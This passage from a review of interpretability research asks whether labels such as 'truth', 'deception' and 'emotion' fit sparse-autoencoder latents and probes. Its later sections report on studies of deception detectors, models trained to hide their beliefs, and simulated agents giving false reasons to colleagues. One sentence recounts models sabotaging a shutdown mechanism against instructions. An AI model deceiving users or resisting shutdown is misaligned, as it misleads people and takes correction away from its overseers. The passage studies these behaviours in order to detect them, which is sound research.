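Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a human concept. The part must be active when the input contains an instance of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must take away or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. These resemble Harding's conditions of information and use. He ends by challenging researchers to show him a network in which individual units meet the first condition and removing them destroys the concept's role.

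Freiesleben doubts that the units found by Network Dissection would pass. In one image classifier, the method matched up to 37 units with "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by only about 8 percent on average, though by 50 percent in one case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference.

That inference is uncertain because units can be redundant. Suppose a classifier has three airplane units and needs only one of them, no matter which, to recognise an airplane. Removing one unit changes nothing, so each would fail the test on its own, but removing all three would stop the classifier from recognising airplanes. Small losses from removing a few units therefore don't show what would happen if all 37 were gone. Testing that would require removing all 37 together and, separately, removing 37 unrelated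 units for comparison, since losing so many could harm the network in general.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran a group test of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Three latents had labels to do with philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact. When they suppressed all three at once, 7 of 72 texts kept their layout but contained meaningless placeholders, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". Suppressing five other groups of three latents, one group at a time, produced no such placeholders in 360 texts, although it damaged the output in other ways.

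The three latents seem able to compensate for one another. The evidence is not conclusive, because suppressing three directions is a larger change than suppressing one. When a single latent was suppressed about as strongly as the group, placeholders appeared in 1 of 90 texts, but the confidence interval for that rate slightly overlaps the group's. No one reading the three labels would expect problems with a tomato soup recipe. Group ablation can reveal a function, but that function may not be the one the labels describe.

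The challenge can also miss concepts that are distributed across many units. If a concept corresponds to a direction spread evenly over 1,000 units, removing one unit barely affects that direction. No unit would pass, even if removing the whole direction destroyed the model's ability to use the concept. Freiesleben's definition allows for distributed representation, because a "model part" can be a combination of parameters or variables, but his closing challenge tests only individual units. If a network fails it, researchers have a reason not to name its units after human concepts, but the network may still represent those concepts. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some of them.

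### Why successful steering is weak evidence for a name

Many directions can produce the same change in output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents whose directions are similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well. If ten latents all make a model more polite, steering alone cannot show which of them, if any, should be named "politeness". The same is true of directions named after emotions.

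The output may also be too coarse to distinguish between labels. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road scenes by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian. The features that responded most to an edit also tended to make the system brake when amplified. This agreement between inputs and effects is good evidence that the features matter for stopping. But red lights, stop signs and pedestrians are all reasons to brake, so the braking doesn't show whether a feature should be named "pedestrian" or "reason to stop".

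Strong steering creates a further difficulty because it takes activations outside their normal range. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added one direction in Qwen at their highest strength, the activation vector became about 57 percent longer and turned by about 50 degrees. Random directions of the same strength also changed what the model wrote about, so a change of topic is not enough to support a label. Standard checks for broken text can miss the damage. In one condition they flagged nothing, although word variety had fallen to about a third of its usual level.

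The effect can change direction as steering gets stronger. Qwen's "AI self-disclaimer" latent fires on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Going by the label, amplifying the latent should produce more disclaimers, but their rate fell from 87.5 percent to 34.4 percent at medium strength and to zero at the highest. At medium strength the model often wrote in a contemplative voice instead, though only 12 of 96 texts were free of heavy repetition.

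A similar latent in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. When the researchers suppressed it, disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 percent, as the label predicts. But the share of texts in which the model wrote as "we" also rose from 6 to 100 percent, and the text remained as varied as usual. A researcher who counted only disclaimers would have confirmed the label and missed the larger effect. Such clean switches may be uncommon. A screen of 50 latents in Qwen found no others, although the text had often broken down before a switch could show.

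Failure to steer is also weak evidence against a name. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of latents that did not respond within the tested range ranged from 2.7 percent in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46 percent in layer 36. A latent might not respond because the steering was too weak at that depth, because other latents compensated, or because the prompt contained nothing for it to affect. Before dropping a label, a researcher should at least try several strengths and prompts, and remove the latent together with others that might have the same effect.

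## Is there one stable thing to name?

The tests described so far check whether a label fits a given latent. But researchers can get a different dictionary of latents from the same network by changing the dictionary's size or the autoencoder's random starting values. If a latent exists only because of such choices, a new word for it would describe the autoencoder rather than the network.

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature on it consists of simpler ones). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls such features canonical units. Most of the evidence so far suggests that autoencoders don't produce such a list, although common features may be fairly stable.

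### Splitting

Larger dictionaries tend to split a broad latent into several narrow ones, as with the letter "P". Leask and colleagues cite another example, in which a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. All four labels can be accurate, so splitting is mostly a reason to qualify existing terms. A word coined for one fragment might not fit the next dictionary, which may divide the same material differently.

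Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries do more than split latents. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse repeated information already there. The smaller dictionaries were incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest, including one that fires on "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest.

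Other latents in the larger dictionaries seemed to combine simpler features. A small dictionary might have separate latents for "blue" and "square" where a larger one has a single latent for "blue square". As in the young dogs example, one latent is then active instead of two, and training rewards having fewer active latents even if the network represents only the simpler features.

To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one dictionary, using only 2,304 new latents. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the correct latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. However, the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the original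 directions, so a latent may contain something its parts don't capture.

"Einstein" is still a good label for that latent. The result matters more for latents that fit no existing word, because such a latent could turn out to be a combination of familiar parts, in which case it would need a phrase rather than a new word.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because the latent fits its label except in a few odd cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on tokens beginning with S. As a classifier for such tokens it had an F1 score of 0.81, where

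F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The latent does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Another latent, which fires on variants of "short", supplies the missing information.

Chanin and colleagues established this by prompting the model for the first letter of "short" and ablating latents one at a time. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other. After they removed the part of that latent's direction that lay along a probe for "starts with S", ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The latent's cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S".

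The cause is again the penalty on active latents. Every instance of "short" begins with S, so the autoencoder can add the S direction to the "short" latent and leave the general S latent off. The researchers reproduced this with four artificial features and an autoencoder with four latents. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but when feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The researchers had built no such exception into feature 0, so it must have come from the autoencoder.

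They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of open-source ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

A researcher who saw only the firing pattern might write "starts with S, except 'short'", which could even lower the label's two-part description length. Worse, they might conclude that the network has a strange category of its own and coin a word for it. A probe for the plain concept can help prevent this. If the probe detects the missing cases and the model treats them as instances of the concept, the familiar name is right for the feature, and the exceptions belong in a note about the latent.

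### Different random seeds

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both saw the same text in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired latents across the two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder weights, which determine when a latent fires, and once using the dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

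Only 42 percent of the latents were shared, and the figure was 30 percent for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the latents in any one autoencoder had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents still had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Since the network is the same in every run, a latent that appears in only one run may still track something real. But its boundaries are partly arbitrary, and another run may divide the same text differently among its latents. These results come mainly from autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs for autoencoders trained with the older penalty on total activation.

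Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about stable units. They assume that activations are sums of a few features from a fixed list, and prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary recovers the most common of these features and larger dictionaries keep them. Their intuition comes from vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could coin "sidewalktree", but would then have trouble describing a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient across many situations.

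They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. In a dictionary of 4,096 directions, about 70 percent had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. They also found a latent for words beginning with "a" that became less accurate as the dictionary grew, as expected from splitting, and then recovered at the largest sizes. The drop in accuracy disappeared when they allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, so splitting may partly result from allowing too few.

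| What changed between dictionaries | Models | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, 32,000 latents | Pythia 160M | 42% |
| Random seed, 131,000 latents | Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Size, from 4,096 to each larger dictionary | Two embedding models | 69–73% |
| Training texts, 16,384 latents | Two embedding models | 26–59% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Peng and colleagues required only the directions to match, and a small dictionary contains mostly common features. Both groups found that latents that rarely fire are less likely to recur. Common features therefore seem fairly stable. Features that have no existing word are probably rare, and rare features often depend on the run. Before coining a word, a researcher should at least train another autoencoder with a different seed, and preferably one of a different size, and check that the candidate appears again.

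### Features that need several dimensions

Several latents can also be pieces of one feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multidimensional feature irreducible if it cannot be split into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might vary independently, and different dog breeds might never be active together, so neither group would count as an irreducible feature.

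The main example from Engels and colleagues is the days of the week. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order. Two latents could describe every point on the circle, but both would usually have to be active, so the penalty on active latents favours many latents that each cover part of the circle. Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping latents with similar directions and looking at each group as a whole. Someone who labelled the latents one by one might correctly write "Monday" and "Tuesday" without ever noticing the order.

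To see whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. The researchers then replaced the position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activations to their average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing all the activations. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so having the circle does not guarantee that a model can use it for this task.

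The evidence supports the name "day of the week" for the whole circle, with the individual days as positions on it. "Time of the week" would be a stronger claim, because it implies that the points between Monday and Tuesday also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

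Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of when a train would leave by about a minute, while an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The researchers conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They note that weekdays are already discrete, so features such as colour could be different.

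### 101 features called "plural nouns"

The reverse problem, which McCann (2026) calls descriptive collision, is that many latents can have the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, a single-author preprint, analyses 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The researchers used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 latents. The exact figures may be slightly off, because McCann reports 470 latents from one model and 277 from the other, with one duplicate, which makes 746, not 722.

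McCann measures the problem in bits. Singling out one of N latents takes log₂ N bits, and a label that n latents share still leaves log₂ n bits to find. For "plural nouns":

- Singling out one latent among 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.50 bits.
- Singling out one among the 101 called "plural nouns" takes log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits.
- The label therefore supplies only about 2.84 of the 9.50 bits.

The average over all 722 latents is much better. A label supplies 6.65 bits and leaves 2.85, as if the reader had to choose among about seven latents. (The similarity between these figures and those for "plural nouns" is a coincidence.)

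An index number already identifies each latent, so a label does not have to. A shared label becomes a problem when someone assumes it refers to only one latent. For example, in the claim that a model uses "the plural noun feature" to choose a verb, the label could refer to any of 101 latents.

### The discrimination score

Detection tests each latent separately, so it does not directly measure whether a label distinguishes one latent from another. McCann proves that if two latents share a label and fire on exactly the same test texts, they get the same detection score. This result is limited, because two such latents could well be duplicates. If two latents share a label but fire on different texts, well-chosen near misses can show that the label is too broad for one or both.

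McCann's proposed discrimination score makes the comparison explicit. For a latent f:

1. Find the latents that fire on the most similar set of texts.
2. For each such neighbour g, choose one text on which f fires and g does not, and another on which g fires and f does not.
3. Show a language model the label of f and ask how likely the latent is to fire on each text.
4. Count how often the text that activates f gets the higher rating.

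A perfect label scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose that f fires on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in news reports. The label "plural nouns" fits "the roots of the equation" and "the voters of the district" equally well, so it should score about 0.5, provided that ties count as half, which McCann's formula omits. The label "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes about 32 times as much computation as ordinary detection. McCann has not yet run it.

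McCann also suggests an easier correction, which divides a label's detection score by the number of latents that share it. This seems a poor substitute. It would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101 even if all 101 latents were duplicates and the label were exactly right. A labeller could also avoid the penalty by rewording the label as "nouns in the plural".

### Duplicates, or differences that the label misses?

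Some of the 101 latents may be duplicates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders for redundancy, which they define as separate latents with almost identical directions. The latents that contributed most to the total activation tended to be more redundant and harder to interpret. Splitting can also produce near-duplicates. Latents in different layers could represent the same concept too, although McCann treats them as necessarily distinct mechanisms. In that case, a single name with the layer number would be enough.

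The researchers who wrote the labels also recorded some differences. Their notes on latents called "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific text and several languages, and some latents predict particular words such as "are" or "were". These notes are in ordinary English, so the labels, which averaged three words, lacked detail rather than vocabulary. For these latents, a qualified term such as "plural nouns in scientific text" would be better than a coined word.

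To decide between the two readings for a pair of latents in one layer, a researcher could collect texts on which only the first latent fires and texts on which only the second does, then see whether people can tell the two sets apart without labels. The researcher could also replace one latent with the other at a matching strength and see whether the model's output changes.

| Texts on which only one latent fires | Effect of replacing one with the other | Suggested name |
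|---|---|---|
| Almost none | None | One shared name |
| People can tell them apart and briefly explain how | Any | The shared term with a qualifier |
| People can tell them apart but need a long explanation | Any | Possibly a new word |
| Few, or people cannot tell them apart | The output changes | The shared term, qualified by the effect |
| People cannot tell them apart | None | One shared name for now |

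A difference between two latents could still be an artifact of the autoencoder. If a dictionary trained with another seed has one latent in place of the two, or divides the same texts differently, the distinction is probably not worth a new word. If the same two latents appear again, the case for naming them separately is stronger.

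## Where have labels such as "truth" and "deception" claimed too much?

A direction that turns up in every dictionary can still have the wrong name. The risk is especially high for probes, because one trained on true and false statements gets the name "truth" but may respond to anything that correlated with truth in those examples. Construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after rather than something correlated with it, matters a lot here because people hope to use such probes to catch language models lying.

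### Truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on a model's activations for simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The directions they found also separated true from false statements on other topics and in other sentence structures, so Marks and Tegmark called them truth directions.

Many other properties coincide with truth in the statements used to train probes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list rival labels such as "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "true or asserted in textbooks". These rivals are hard to rule out because researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth or falsity they are sure of. Mistakes in the data can even favour a rival. For example, one dataset labels as true the claim that humans have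 five senses, which is widely believed but disputable.

Levinstein and Herrmann used negation to test two earlier kinds of probe, though not Marks and Tegmark's. For the first kind, they trained small networks to classify statements as true or false from the activations of LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of statements about scientific facts, a topic left out of their training. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing. Training on the original scientific facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 percent.

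The second kind, contrast-consistent search, does without labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and looks for a probe p that minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes met both requirements but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. In the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so they had mostly learned to detect negation. Further consistency requirements would not single out truth either, because other properties can meet them too. For example, the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both also add up to 1.

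*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) later proposed that the negation problem depends more on the choice of language model than on the probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that it also depends on the layer. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. It is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 if the probe gets every comparison backwards.

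In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. In layers 4 to 10, however, it scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that responded to whether the city and the country belong together would give this result, so "matching city and country" seems a better name than "truth" in those layers. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled negation well.

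Other changes to the input still made probes fail. A probe trained on claims about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations carried the information in a different direction. Placing the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement was enough to make the new direction almost perpendicular to the old one. Poulis and colleagues note that their harder statements are also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

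Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and specific truth directions. Probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B for one kind of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, which shows that a general direction exists even if narrower training misses it.

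The general truth direction meets Harding's information condition, but perhaps not her use condition. When Ying and colleagues steered with directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers. Steering with the general direction made it perform slightly worse.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap in six open models. Probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in all six, but several models made little use of this information in their answers until post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

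"Correctness of simple factual statements" is a safer name than "truth" for the directions in middle layers, and the label should specify the layer and the prompt. The evidence no longer supports the view that truth probes detect only negation or its absence, but it does not justify an unqualified "truth" label either.

### Deception probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained two of the best-known deception probes. For the first, a model processed the same facts after being told to be either honest or dishonest. For the second, it played characters who had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. They acknowledged that their probes might detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself.

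Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Position*, which argues that research on humanlike misbehaviour in AI needs stronger evidence. They gave Llama 3.3 70B tasks that involve falsehoods or lies but no attempt to fool the user. In one, the model plays a game of "wrong answers only" and describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. In another, it plays an actor rehearsing a student's excuse about his grandmother's surgery. All the responses count as honest, so any that a probe flags is a false positive.

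| Task | Responses wrongly flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, rehearsing a line | 87–100% with both probes |
| Playing an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Under 36% with both probes |
| Playing a medieval peasant | 96% with the role-play probe, 4% with the instruction probe |

These results count heavily against the label "intent to deceive", but no simple replacement fits all of them. "False statement" would explain the results for sarcasm and the game, but not why the instruction probe rarely flagged the peasant, who claims, for example, that the eye can see evil spirits. "Role-play" does not explain why both probes mostly did not flag the alien. The alien may have said fewer false things, since one published answer correctly names Russia as the largest country. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes detect some mixture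 of role-play, false information and text related to deception, and they limit this conclusion to the probes they tested.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests specific alternative explanations of what a probe detects. In its compliance test, the model is told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe should score "(13)" higher if it responds to truth and "[11]" higher if it responds to obedience. The likelihood test shows the model examples of rewarded errors to make the false answer more probable. A third test gives the model a character who privately holds a false belief.

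They also asked the model factual questions while it played characters such as a flat-earther, and compared its replies with the ordinary assistant's. If each reply follows its own prompt, a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt, so they repeated the comparison with both replies placed after the character's prompt. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Each reply after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
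|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, from instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Deception, from role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Truth, from simple statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The instruction probe looks useful in the first column but falls below chance in the second. All three older probes fail the compliance test badly, which suggests that "obedient answer" describes part of what they respond to. The new probe resembles the truth probe above it, but its training data also included questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, so obedience and truth conflicted during training. Von Klinski and colleagues note that they designed this probe to pass the three tests, so its results with the characters are better evidence.

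A detector that passes such tests might still fail to catch a model that has learned to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) evaluated detectors on 13 models trained to hide their beliefs, after checking those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Activation-based detectors did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie.

### What counts as deception?

Researchers disagree about which examples are deceptive, which makes it harder to build better probes. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false answer as honest, because the character doesn't know the right answer and nobody is trying to fool the user. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false answer as a lie, because it contradicts the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition for safety, since a falsehood can mislead users whatever produced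 it. Both definitions are defensible, but a probe that fits one will misclassify some examples under the other.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss the problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). Strategic deception normally means inducing a false belief in someone to achieve a goal, so a researcher labelling an example has to know what the model believes and is trying to do. According to Gupta and colleagues, Smith and colleagues argue that many responses that look deceptive may be reflexive reactions to cues in the prompt. Looking only for known falsehoods or relying on the model's written reasoning avoids the question of intent.

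Benchmarks can also leave out the facts that a label depends on. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, whose creators report 97.1 percent agreement with human judgements. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt omits the fact that would make an answer deceptive. In one scenario, a prompt asks the model to give a tax auditor a certificate for a $50,000 donation but doesn't say that the donation never happened, so a model that complies may be treating the donation as real.

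Deception also differs from lying. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. Even an accurate probe for false statements would be the wrong tool for detecting such deception.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by defining deception in terms of behaviour. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) placed AI agents in a simulated company. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a certain colleague. When other agents asked about their choice of task, 107 of the 135 agents that acted on this preference gave false or misleading reasons. Taraz and colleagues call this deception because the agents systematically tried to cause a false belief, but make no claim about the agents' intent.

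With that definition, "deception" can still be used as a name for behaviour. "Cues associated with deception" would be a more accurate name for the two probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

### Three levels of evidence

Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers state which of three kinds of claim they are making. The simulated company can illustrate each kind, although the second and third examples are invented:

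- **Behavioural.** A model does something at a certain rate, in a given setting and by a given measure. The 107 of 135 agents are evidence of this kind.
- **Functional.** The behaviour reliably has some effect in realistic conditions. A researcher might show that human colleagues who read the agents' excuses come to believe them, and that this holds across different tasks and wordings.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** A particular factor produces the behaviour. A researcher might find a direction in the activations, remove it, and show that the false excuses stop while the agents' other abilities stay intact.

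Researchers need not establish these levels in order. They could establish a narrow mechanism without showing that it does any harm. A deception probe's accuracy does not by itself support a causal claim. Gupta and colleagues complain that readers often take words such as "deception" as claims about causes when the study has shown only behaviour.

Even a claim about behaviour depends on how the behaviour is measured. Some models become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, and researchers usually have another language model judge their responses. When Gupta and colleagues rescored a fixed set of responses from one such model, the share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on the judge and on whether borderline scores counted.

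### The case for human terms

Gupta and colleagues do not want to ban human terms. They accept that a word such as "deception" helps researchers communicate a risk quickly and decide what to look for. They also accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring a model, because waiting for proof of a mechanism could be dangerous.

A stronger defence is that human terms help people predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that people may treat a system as having beliefs and desires if doing so lets them predict what it will do. On this view, "deception" describes the agents in the simulated company well if it leads to correct predictions, for instance that they will give honest reasons when they have nothing to hide and will invent further excuses when someone questions the first.

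This defence requires testing the human term against its rivals. In one case that Gupta and colleagues recount, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when the prompt told them to allow it, and the researchers investigated this as self-preservation. If that description were right, clearer instructions should make little difference. A follow-up study found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task, so "task completion" predicted at least that part of the behaviour better.

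A term's predictive success also supports applying it only to the thing whose behaviour it predicts. If "deceptive" predicts what an agent will tell its colleagues, that is a reason to call the agent deceptive, but not yet a reason to apply the word to a direction in the agent's activations, which may also respond to sarcasm. Labels for emotions have the same problem.

### Harm and refusal

Assistants usually refuse requests that they recognise as harmful, so a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may represent the harm, the coming refusal, or both. A label such as "harmful" does not distinguish between these possibilities. Gupta and colleagues cite the refusal direction found in several open models as a good example of causal evidence, because general abilities stayed almost the same when the refusals changed. This evidence supports the name "refusal", but not the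 claim that the direction represents harm.

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests or accept harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues examined such cases in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) and found that the models represented harmfulness and refusal in different directions. A model could accept a request while representing it as harmful. The two properties therefore need separate labels, roughly "this is harmful" and "I will refuse". Both labels are ordinary English, so there is no need to coin a word.

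### Texture and shape

In an older example, from the mid-2010s, image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recognised cats and elephants very accurately. Shape and texture could explain this accuracy equally well, because in ordinary photographs things shaped like cats also have cat fur. Many researchers assumed that the networks identified objects mainly by shape, as people do.

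In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture by making images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. People shown a cat with an elephant's skin nearly always answered "cat", while standard networks usually answered "elephant". Networks trained on images with unreliable textures relied much more on shape, so the bias came largely from the training data. "Cat" is still a fair name for the classifier's output on ordinary photographs, but using it for what the network detects suggests that standard networks recognise cats as people do, which they mostly did not.

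### What the errors share

In each case, two properties almost always occurred together in the examples, and researchers named the result after the one that interested them. In the data for the instruction probe, for instance, the prompt alone was enough to tell the honest examples from the dishonest ones. Detecting either property would have given high accuracy, so neither high accuracy nor more examples of the same kind could reveal the mistake.

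The errors also tended toward labels that claimed too much. "Truth" is more abstract than "matching city and country", and "deception" implies more about a model than "disobedient answer". These errors don't justify the default preference for lower descriptions found in some versions of Morgan's canon, because in the middle layers "correct statement" predicts the results on negated sentences and "matching city and country" does not.

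Examples in which the properties conflict can help decide between two labels, but only if somebody has thought of both. One of Cooney's probes reads a model's activations as the model answers the question "Did you lie?". On Google's Gemma 4, it scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for rival concepts. But when true and false replies both followed a character's prompt, its AUROC was 0.17, where chance is 0.5, and nobody has identified what it was responding to.

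## Do psychological terms such as "emotion" fit what is found in language models?

Emotion words imply even more than "deception" does. Desperate people recognise that their situation is bad, feel something about it and become more likely to take drastic measures. A researcher who calls a direction "desperate" may have evidence for only one of these. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied such directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concluded that the model exhibits "functional emotions". Their experiments give good evidence that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect its behaviour. Critics dispute whether that justifies the word "emotion", even when qualified by "functional".

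### Extracting 171 emotion vectors

The researchers began with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and computed a direction for each:

1. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.
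2. The researchers ran the model on each story and averaged its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions.
4. They removed the directions that explained half of the variance in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues.

In symbols, the vector for emotion e is

v = (mₑ − m) − Σ [(mₑ − m)·uᵢ] uᵢ

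where mₑ is the average for that emotion, m is the average across emotions, and the u's are the neutral directions, each of length 1. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

All the emotions had the same 100 topics, so the subtraction in step 3 should cancel most of the effect of topic. Step 4 is meant to remove other properties unrelated to emotion, though the researchers think some probably remain.

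Like the supervised methods described earlier, this method starts from a word, so every vector had a familiar name before anyone computed it. Sofroniew and colleagues say that they could have extracted vectors for hunger or physical soreness in the same way. The existence of a "desperate" vector is therefore weak evidence of anything like desperation, and whether the name is justified depends on what activates the vector and what effects it has.

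### What activates the vectors

The first test used 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, a user has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings left and has just received an eviction notice. This message should activate the "desperate" vector. The vectors were generally active on the messages meant to activate them, but "loving" was active on all 12, including one in which somebody was breaking into the user's home. The researchers measured activations at the last token before the model's reply, so "loving" may reflect the caring reply the model was about to give. In a separate test, activations at this token predicted those during the reply (r = 0.87) better than activations at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

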